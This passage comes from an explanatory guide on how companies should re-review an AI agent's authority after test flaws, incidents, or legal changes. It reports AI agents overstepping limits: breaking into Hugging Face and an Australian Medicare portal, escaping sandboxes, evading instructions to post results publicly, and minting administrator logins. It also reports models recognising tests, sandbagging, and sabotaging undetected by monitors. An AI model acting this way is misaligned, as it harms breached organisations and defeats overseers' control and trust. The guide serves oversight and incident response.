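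The accounts-payable company could face the same choice on a smaller scale. If the agent pays an 8,000-euro invoice in two halves, one scorer will count the task as completed and another will count it as an out-of-scope action. With a few dozen large invoices in the test set, the failure rate could be 1% or 6% depending on who is scoring. The company should write down the scoring rule before it sees the results, and if a new kind of shortcut appears, it should report the failure rate with the shortcut counted as a failure and without.

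A test may also miss failures that occur before the agent's final action. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) distinguishes what an agent looks up from what it finally does. The agent searched for data outside its limits in every run that put it under pressure, but acted on that data in only about one in seven of those runs. An evaluation that counts only completed harm would show almost no problem with an agent that had assembled several hundred ineligible contacts and was one decision away from writing to them. For the accounts-payable agent, an out-of-scope attempt that the payment system rejects should count as a failure of the agent, even though no money moved.

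Checklists can miss a decline that people notice. Zhang and Esposito found that reviewers' average overall impression of a trial version of the interviewing agent fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the scores on the nine-part checklist barely moved. The company could add a similar question to its scoring form, asking clerks whether anything about the agent's handling of the invoice seemed odd.

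### When the model recognises the test

A test is meant to show how an agent behaves in ordinary work. If the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently during the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would score 0.5. Within each developer's commercial range, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, the study doesn't show whether they think about being tested unprompted or act on it.

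Developers usually estimate how often a model recognises a test unprompted by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. At that level, a safety score is hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

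A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is not always good news, because the model can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from AISI on two Claude models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only the unprompted remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests.

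Donnelly and colleagues then looked for a way to detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. They trained an open model to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods that read a model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The researchers describe this as an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous clues. A company that uses a vendor's closed model cannot use these methods, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

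It is less clear how much a model's recognition of a test distorts the results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested changed its behaviour. But Donnelly and colleagues mention work on open models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers. The direction of the distortion is also uncertain, since Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

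The company can at least remove the obvious clues that the agent is being tested. Its test set should use real past invoices with real supplier names, not invoices from "Test Supplier GmbH" dated 1 January. It can also add a few prepared invoices to the agent's normal queue each month and block the actual transfers. If the agent handles these worse than the same kind of invoice in the official test, the official score overstates how well it performs in normal work.

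### When the agent's reasoning reveals less

Much of the evidence about cheating and test recognition comes from reading what models write while they work. The comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that this writing may be becoming less informative. When OpenAI tested Astra by pushing it to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text.

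These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but they don't show that it hides anything in ordinary use. Even so, the technology news site The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI's technical staff as "deeply worried" by the trend, because reading the reasoning "has no good substitute now".

Astra's test results are better, but its reasoning is less readable, which makes the results harder to interpret. In June, before Astra's release, METR wrote that it found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less openly, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A model that really behaved better would also show less misbehaviour. Test scores and reasoning records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a deployer has even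 less evidence than METR, which had access to Sol's unedited reasoning.

If an approval relied on software that scans the agent's reasoning, a month without alerts is now weaker evidence of good behaviour, even though the report the director receives looks the same. Checks on actions, such as comparing each payment with the invoice and the supplier file, don't lose their value in this way.

### Whether an uninformative test should cost the agent its authority

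Suppose the company concludes that its 600 test tasks have expired, though nothing suggests that the agent has become worse. The director then has to decide whether to keep the payment limit at 5,000 euros.

The case for lowering the agent's authority rests on why it was granted. The director accepted the risk because the tests showed a tolerable failure rate. If they no longer show that, the reason is gone, even though the agent may be as reliable as before. Shajari's model works on this principle and lets authority recover once there is new evidence. Lowering the authority also gives the team that runs the agent a reason to replace a bad test. If the agent kept its authority without the evidence, the team would gain little from a new test and could lose that authority if the results were poor.

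The opposing argument is that missing evidence is not evidence of harm. Finding a flaw in the test doesn't make the agent any more likely to pay a fraudster. Lowering the limit would certainly take up clerks' time and delay payments, while the benefit is uncertain. A rule that authority must shrink "until a better test exists" could also last a long time, as the replacement of one faulty programming test by another suggests. The rule may also discourage staff from looking for flaws, because they would lose the agent's help if they found one.

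METR's handling of Sol offers some support for the second argument. After rejecting its own numbers, METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the most capable existing models, rather than assuming the worst. But OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to review and approve METR's report, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR was also assessing how capable the model was. A trend is a reasonable guide to that, but a much weaker guide to whether a particular agent will stay within its permissions.

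OpenAI took a middle course with Astra. It released the model although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, relied more on its better results in alignment tests, and extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model with tools. This is a sensible response to weaker evidence, but part of the added protection depends on the same reasoning that has become harder to monitor. OpenAI modelled the external system on its internal monitoring, which reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

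Both arguments are partly right. When a test expires, the director can justify less to an auditor or to the owners of the money, even though the agent is no more likely to fail than before. How much authority to withdraw depends on what other evidence remains and on what the limits outside the agent would still prevent.

The agent's live record may supply some of the missing evidence. If the agent has made 40,000 payments and clerks have found few errors in the ones they checked, that is good evidence about ordinary invoices, probably better than the March test. It is very weak evidence about invoices with hidden instructions if none of the invoices the agent paid contained any. If the expired test was the company's only evidence on that point, the agent can still read invoices, draft emails and perhaps pay small amounts, but the company no longer has evidence to support letting it make large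 payments based on outside documents.

To find the right amount, the director can ask what limit would have been acceptable without the test. With a payment system that rejects suppliers not on file, and a supplier file that the agent can't edit, the answer might be 1,000 euros, in which case the other 4,000 depended on the test.

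## Incidents: which events should reopen the authorisation, and how fast

On Monday, the accounts-payable agent pays a supplier's invoice for 1,840 euros. On Wednesday, it submits a second payment for the same invoice. A clerk checking outgoing payments notices the duplicate and cancels it before the bank sends the money.

An incident is an event in which an agent crosses its delegated boundary or almost does. If it causes no harm, it is a near miss. The second payment was a near miss because the company had authorised the agent to pay each invoice only once, and the clerk stopped the payment in time. An agent can also cause harm within its boundary, as the patching agent did when it deleted firewall logs, which its permissions allowed. Such harm should also reopen the authorisation, because it means the boundary was in the wrong place.

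### Why a breach without damage counts

Whether a breach does damage often depends on luck or on someone else's care. If clerks check one payment in ten at random, each duplicate they catch suggests about nine others they didn't see. The company should search its past payments for duplicates before concluding that it has lost nothing.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent that tried to end every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out and never ran. OpenAI rated the event low-severity, which fits the outcome, but only the time-out prevented damage.

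Near misses can also come before a serious incident with the same cause. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) list several earlier signs:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet from environments that should have been isolated, and saw one using an improvised message board.
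- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board. On-call staff decided that the test could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.
- On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, agents had internet access again. Three days later they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

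OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They repaired the service and let the tests resume before anyone had explained the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI picked out these signals after it knew the outcome. A laboratory that runs agents on this scale probably sees many odd events that lead to nothing, so the case doesn't show how often a near miss precedes real damage. It does show that staff had two weeks between the June alarm and the break-in, and that investigating the alarm properly would have been a small burden compared with the break-in.

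### Where the incident happened

The company will hear about incidents that didn't involve its own agent. What they mean for its boundary depends on where they happened.

| Source of the incident | What it provides evidence about | First step for the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own agent | The whole arrangement that it authorised | Limit the agent and look for the cause |
| Another deployer's agent on the same model | How the model may behave | Check whether its own permissions would allow the same action |
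| A shared tool or supplier | The surroundings, whichever model the agent uses | Find out where it uses the tool and replace the logins involved |
| The vendor's internal tests | What the model, or a related one, may do with fewer safeguards | Ask which model and safeguards were involved |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident of the second kind. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. A company with an agent on that model would need to check what its agent can reach. If the agent can open any link in an invoice, the company might restrict it to known suppliers' sites. If it has no internet access, the boundary may not need to change.

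Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The same partner had built all four evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anyone else using that partner's evaluations therefore had reason to check whether theirs were connected too, whichever vendor's model they tested. Besides the partner's mistake, Anthropic blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

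The vendor's internal tests are the hardest to interpret. An internal research model, unavailable to customers and running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, also took part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and control software. A company that calls the model through the API and writes its own instructions can't assume the same reduction.

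Public accounts of an incident sometimes give too little detail to act on. Google confirmed in September that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news item, calls this the first known case of its kind, although one of Anthropic's incidents dates from January. A deployer using Gemini would have to ask Google which version was involved to know whether its own approval was affected.

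### Contain, preserve, find the cause, then review

After an incident, the company should first prevent further damage, then save the records, and then find the cause. It should decide what the agent may do in future only after it has found the cause, because otherwise it may fix the wrong thing.

The need for speed depends on how much the agent could do while people discuss the alarm. For payments, the most it could send is:

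E = r × L × t

Here r is the number of payments per hour, L is the limit per payment, and t is the time in hours. With 200 payments in an eight-hour day and a limit of 5,000 euros per payment, E is 62,500 euros after half an hour and 1 million euros after a full day. Ordinary mistakes would cost far less, but a fraudster who controlled the agent would aim for the maximum.

For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now gives responders 30 minutes after they are first paged to show that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the agent to continue. On 27 June, staff could let the test run because nothing required them to stop it.

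Stopping the agent may not be enough. According to Axios, another OpenAI model in a separate test found key material left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator login. The accounts-payable company should also cancel any payments the agent has queued, replace its login and look for anything it has created or stored.

The next step is to preserve records, because repairs can destroy them. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in July, it also cleared the message board. OpenAI could still quote an entry from May in its later account, but a company with poorer logs might have lost that evidence for good. Before anyone corrects the accounts-payable agent, staff should copy its memory, instructions and tool versions, the invoice, and the log of its requests. The agent must not be able to edit these copies.

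Anthropic could find its fourth incident, and check for others as serious, only because it had kept old transcripts. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, and there it found the fourth, which dated from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

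Staff can find the cause of the duplicate payment by replaying the invoice with a stand-in for the payment form and changing one thing at a time. The cause may be the model, the permissions, the instructions or the surroundings, and each needs a different fix.

| Cause | What staff find | Change to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The agent sees that the invoice is marked as paid and pays it anyway, under every version of the instructions | The agent prepares payments and a clerk releases them until a better model passes the tests |
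| Permissions | The agent's login lets it pay an invoice that the accounting system has closed | The agent may pay only open invoices, and the 5,000-euro limit stays |
| Instructions | A recent edit tells the agent to pay again if no confirmation arrives within a minute | The company restores the earlier text and retests the agent, which then gets its old boundary back |
| Surroundings | The supplier sent the same bill twice under different invoice numbers | The agent refers a bill to a clerk if it matches a recent payment to the same supplier |

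More than one of these can be true. The instruction to pay again may have done no harm until the payment system slowed down. A rule that only open invoices can be paid would have prevented the duplicate in every case except the last. The company should add that rule, not just reverse the latest change, even if the instructions were the immediate cause.

As with the test tasks, a short run without failures is weak evidence. An agent that still paid twice in 26% of attempts would pass ten replays in a row about 5% of the time.

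OpenAI went through all these steps with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got round the restrictions that should have stopped it. The conflicting instructions, a weakness in the model's environment and its persistence all contributed, whereas earlier models had stopped when they met the same restrictions.

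OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged the rest to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention. It doesn't give dates for the pause or a catch rate, and it warns that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same action.

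OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its investigators linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. It monitored agents' reasoning in most internal coding work, but not in the cybersecurity tests that led to the intrusion. A company whose agent makes a duplicate payment should likewise check any other agent that uses the same payment form, such as one that reimburses travel expenses.

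### How long the news can take

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had blocked its access to some information, and the agent found another way in. It read parts of internal program files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

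Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach in Australian time (the US date of the breach was 18 June).

Services Australia was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tips, and nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

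The Hugging Face case moved faster because the victim noticed the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the vendor | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
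| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Before 30 July | By 30 July | By 9 September | 30 July |
| Fourth organisation (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | – | – | September |

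All dates are in 2026, and a dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited here.

The notices in the table went to organisations whose systems an agent had entered. A company that ran its own agent on the same vendor's models would probably have learned of the Medicare breach from the news, 97 days after it happened. A vendor's notice is therefore a good reason to start a review, but the company can't rely on it to limit damage, so it needs its own checks on the agent's actions.

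The company also needs to keep its logs long enough to investigate a late notice. If it deletes them after 60 days, it can't check what an agent did 83 days ago. Anthropic's January incident became public more than seven months after it happened. Someone should check the inbox for vendor notices every working day. These notices are no longer rare. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

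### What the laboratories did to their own agents

OpenAI reduced its agents' authority in several steps. It began stopping the relevant test runs on 19 July, quarantined the research model behind most of the intrusion, and later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. It resumed workloads one at a time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI first restored a more limited way of running code and cut standing privileges, access that stays in place even when nobody needs it. Many workloads could not resume until OpenAI had upgraded their environments.

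On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped and reached the internet, and that it fixed the weaknesses they found.

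In July, OpenAI repaired a service and resumed testing, and agents were back on the internet the same day. In October, it resumed only after agents had attacked the repaired environment. The accounts-payable company can follow the October approach on a small scale by sending its corrected agent duplicate invoices, forged reminders and missing confirmations before it restores payments.

By the start of December 2026, OpenAI had resumed training under tighter limits than before the summer. The company said in a November statement, summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, that its frontier training environments have no live internet access and that a central control can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Agents in internal use still have wider access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the models' own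 behaviour for those agents.

Outside confirmation is incomplete. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and controls. California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control".

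Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but told reporters that the delay had nothing to do with any incident. The delay therefore isn't evidence of how Anthropic responds to incidents.

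### When ordinary companies narrowed their agents' permissions

Several large and mid-sized US banks cut back their agents' access after the OpenAI incidents, although no bank had been affected. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report, says that they set up internal teams to study how the models had got past restrictions and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses. Banks then restricted the agents' credentials and separated the agents from critical systems. One source said that banks were also limiting how long an agent can work, blocking its access to passwords and records, and preparing backup plans in case they had to shut an agent down.

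The banks treated an incident at a vendor as a reason to review their own boundaries. They usually don't control the model, and most of their changes concern the permissions and surroundings that they do control. The report names neither the banks nor its sources, and it gives no figures on what the restrictions cost or prevented. One source said the Hugging Face incident had made banks more hesitant to adopt the latest models.

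### What the law requires, and when

Two laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but neither is likely to cover a duplicate payment.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
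| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

These are outer limits. Under the EU Act, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A deployer of a high-risk system that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act. The California law mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably doesn't cover the Medicare breach.

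Even a 15-day deadline would have brought the Medicare notice forward by only two weeks, from 10 September to 27 August. This assumes the deadline ran from 12 August, by which date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach. Most of the delay came in the 54 days before then, and a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten that period. Both laws also require reports to public authorities, not to other companies that use the model.

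### When a strict trigger discourages reporting

If the company suspends its agent for two days after every reported near miss, and there are three reports a month, clerks would have to process payments by hand for six days a month. The clerk who noticed the duplicate would create extra work for herself and her colleagues by reporting it, so she might cancel the payment and say nothing. The team that runs the agent would have the same incentive to stay quiet. The company could then learn less about its agent under a strict rule than under a lenient one.

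A lenient rule can also go wrong, as the June alarm at OpenAI shows. The staff on duty could use their judgement, and they let the test continue. They may not have understood what they were seeing, just as a clerk may not understand an unusual invoice. Their decision doesn't suggest that they feared the consequences of stopping the test.

The company can reduce both problems by requiring a report of every near miss but suspending the agent only for events it has listed in advance. The list might include money reaching the wrong account, the agent working around a refusal, or the same near miss happening twice. For anything else, someone outside the agent's team reviews the report within a day, and the agent keeps working in the meantime except on the invoice concerned. OpenAI made a similar adjustment to the monitor for its long-running model. The first version was deliberately cautious,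 and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

Software should generate as many of these reports as possible, because people may have reasons not to report. The payment system can log every rejected attempt and every payment that matches an earlier one, and the company can compare that log with the clerks' reports. If the system records eight suspected duplicates in a month and the clerks report none, the company should find out whether the clerks missed them or have stopped reporting.

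## Changes in law and in contract

A change in law or contract can end an agent's permission to act even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the accounts-payable company's bank announces new terms that forbid AI agents from making payments starting 1 May. On that day, the agent still has the model, tools and test results that the finance director approved, and the payment form still works. Repeating the tests would not reveal the problem, because they measure what the agent does, not whether the bank's terms allow it.

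A change in law or contract often comes with a date, unlike an incident or a falling test score. Legislatures usually pass laws months before they take effect, and contracts usually state a notice period. The agent's authority should narrow or end on the day the change takes effect. If the next scheduled review is on 1 September, waiting for it would mean four months of payments in breach of the bank's terms.

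On the day the company learns of the new terms, it can set the agent's payment login to expire on 30 April. The login then stops working unless the director approves another arrangement first. A calendar reminder is less reliable, because the agent keeps its authority if the person who set the reminder is on holiday.

Some changes give less warning. A court ruling or a revision to a vendor's published policy can take effect the day it appears. Someone therefore has to monitor the laws and contracts named in the authorisation record, much as a script monitors the hash of the agent's instructions.

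### California's limits on automated dismissal

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. The definition of such a system extends well beyond generative AI and could include an attendance tracker. It covers any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human judgement, and materially affects people.

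When an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a second rule requires a person to corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the employer must also tell the employee in writing that it primarily relied on the system and that a person corroborated the result, and name a contact.

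A hypothetical warehouse operator in California has a personnel agent that reads attendance records, sends written warnings and dismisses employees after three warnings. The table covers only SB 947, but other laws, such as those against discrimination, limit the agent on both dates.

| Task | Agent's authority on 30 June 2027 | Agent's authority on 1 July 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written warnings | Decides and sends them | Drafts them; a supervisor checks the records and decides |
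| Dismissals | Ends the employment after three warnings | Recommends dismissal; a person corroborates it, and the employee receives the written notice |
| Attendance summaries | Prepares them for managers | Unchanged, but the two rules apply if a manager bases discipline on them |
| Ranking job applicants | Ranks them | Unchanged, because the law covers only discipline and dismissal |

If the operator waited for an annual review on 1 October 2027, an agent that sent ten warnings a week would send about 130 after the ban began. Cases already under way also need attention, because if the agent queues a dismissal on 30 June for delivery on 2 July, the operator may have to argue about when the decision was made. Ending the agent's authority a few weeks early avoids that argument and gives supervisors time to practise.

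Corroborating an agent's warnings takes time. If the agent proposes 40 warnings a month and a supervisor spends 45 minutes on each, the work takes 30 hours a month. An operator that doesn't set aside those hours would struggle to show that anyone had corroborated the warnings.

The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review expects litigation over the term. Until a court rules, the operator would be wise to treat borderline cases as covered. A ruling would be a reason to review the table again.

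Employees can also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about them that the system used. National Law Review's *California's Latest Employment Laws* advises employers to confirm that their vendors can supply the information needed for the notices. If the operator's vendor can't, the operator may have to stop using the agent for dismissals, even if a supervisor checks every case.

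Newsom signed several workplace laws on the same day, but they take effect on different dates. AB 1883, which bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states, applies from 1 January 2027, with an exception for safety. If the personnel agent also judges employees' moods from camera images, it could have to stop doing so six months before it loses the power to dismiss anyone.

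A company should start preparing when a bill passes, but set the end date for an agent's authority only once the bill becomes law. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, announced the approval of SB 947 while the bill still needed the governor's signature. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill of the same name in 2025. The 2025 bill also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, so an employer that withdrew its agent's authority over hiring in anticipation would have acted on a law that never took effect.

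### When a change makes the deployer a provider

The EU AI Act classes systems that help decide on hiring, promotion or dismissal as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops such a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Deployers have fewer duties, but a deployer that changes a system can become its provider.

The main test under the EU AI Act is whether the system has undergone a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system reaches the market or enters service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check of whether the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

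Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current deployer will keep using it. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption resembles the transition envelope, except that the provider lists the changes as part of a legal procedure. US rules on change plans for medical devices are based on a similar idea.

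Article 25 gives three ways in which a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these is probably the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a manager asks the accounts-payable agent to compare how accurately the clerks process invoices and to recommend one of them for promotion. The model and tools stay the same, but the agent now evaluates workers. Once the high-risk duties apply, the company would probably count as the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

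The original vendor would have to provide information to help, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company should therefore read the contract's list of permitted uses before giving the agent a new kind of task.

The Act has no special rule for replacing a model, so it is harder to say whether doing so is a substantial modification. If the provider of a recruitment system planned the switch in its assessment, the deployer may be able to continue as before. If the deployer connects the system to another vendor's model on its own initiative, it runs a much greater risk of becoming the provider. Model changes also matter for older systems because, under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin become subject to them only after a significant change in design.

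Under Article 26, companies that remain deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum would have been long enough for the Medicare breach, but not for Anthropic's January incident.

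Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if the deployer has reason to believe that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. These duties apply even if no harm has occurred, so an employer that finds its personnel agent recommending older workers for dismissal far more often than younger ones with similar records can't wait for a complaint.

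### When the date moves

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A postponement should also lead to a re-review, because an approval may depend on the original date. For example, a German employer might have planned to let its personnel agent recommend promotions from August 2026 because it expected the vendor to have completed a conformity assessment and supplied proper instructions for human oversight by then. After the Omnibus, the vendor could put both off for 16 months. If nobody reviewed the approval again, the agent would gain the wider role on schedule without the evidence meant to justify it.

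The opposite mistake does less harm. If the employer had set the agent's authority to end on 1 August because it didn't expect to be ready for the new duties, the agent would stop even though the law no longer required it to. Someone would soon notice and could decide whether to restore the authority.

The employer must also check which other laws still apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions, but an employer that introduced automatic dismissals because the AI Act's duties had moved would be overlooking it.

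### Reviews that privacy law and bank supervisors expect

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Under Article 35(11), the organisation must, where necessary, review whether the processing still follows that assessment, at least when the risk changes. The article sets no interval, so the organisation can't meet this duty merely by reviewing the processing every January.

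The trigger is a change in risk, whether or not the system has changed. A new snapshot that handles the same data in the same way may leave the risk to employees much as it was. But if the personnel agent starts to store notes about why people were ill, the risk rises even if the model stays the same. The company could use the same evidence for its impact assessment and its authorisation record, but it should record the two conclusions separately, because an agent may be reliable enough for the company's purposes and still collect too much about the people it assesses.

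Bank supervisors have long dealt with models that banks use but did not build. For many years, the main US text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. The agencies expected banks to apply the same principles to vendors' models as to their own, with some adjustments because vendors may keep the workings secret. Banks were to obtain the vendor's test results, compare the model's output with their own outcomes, and plan for the model becoming unavailable.

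These expectations fit a vendor's AI model reasonably well, but the supervisors wrote them for models used in work such as lending and valuation. Those models produce estimates and don't log in to systems or send payments. Supervisors can also revise or replace their guidance, so a bank should record which version it relied on and check whether the text in force covers AI agents. If it doesn't, the bank still has to justify the agent's authority, but it can't cite the guidance to do so.

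### Whether a user can authorise an agent that a website forbids

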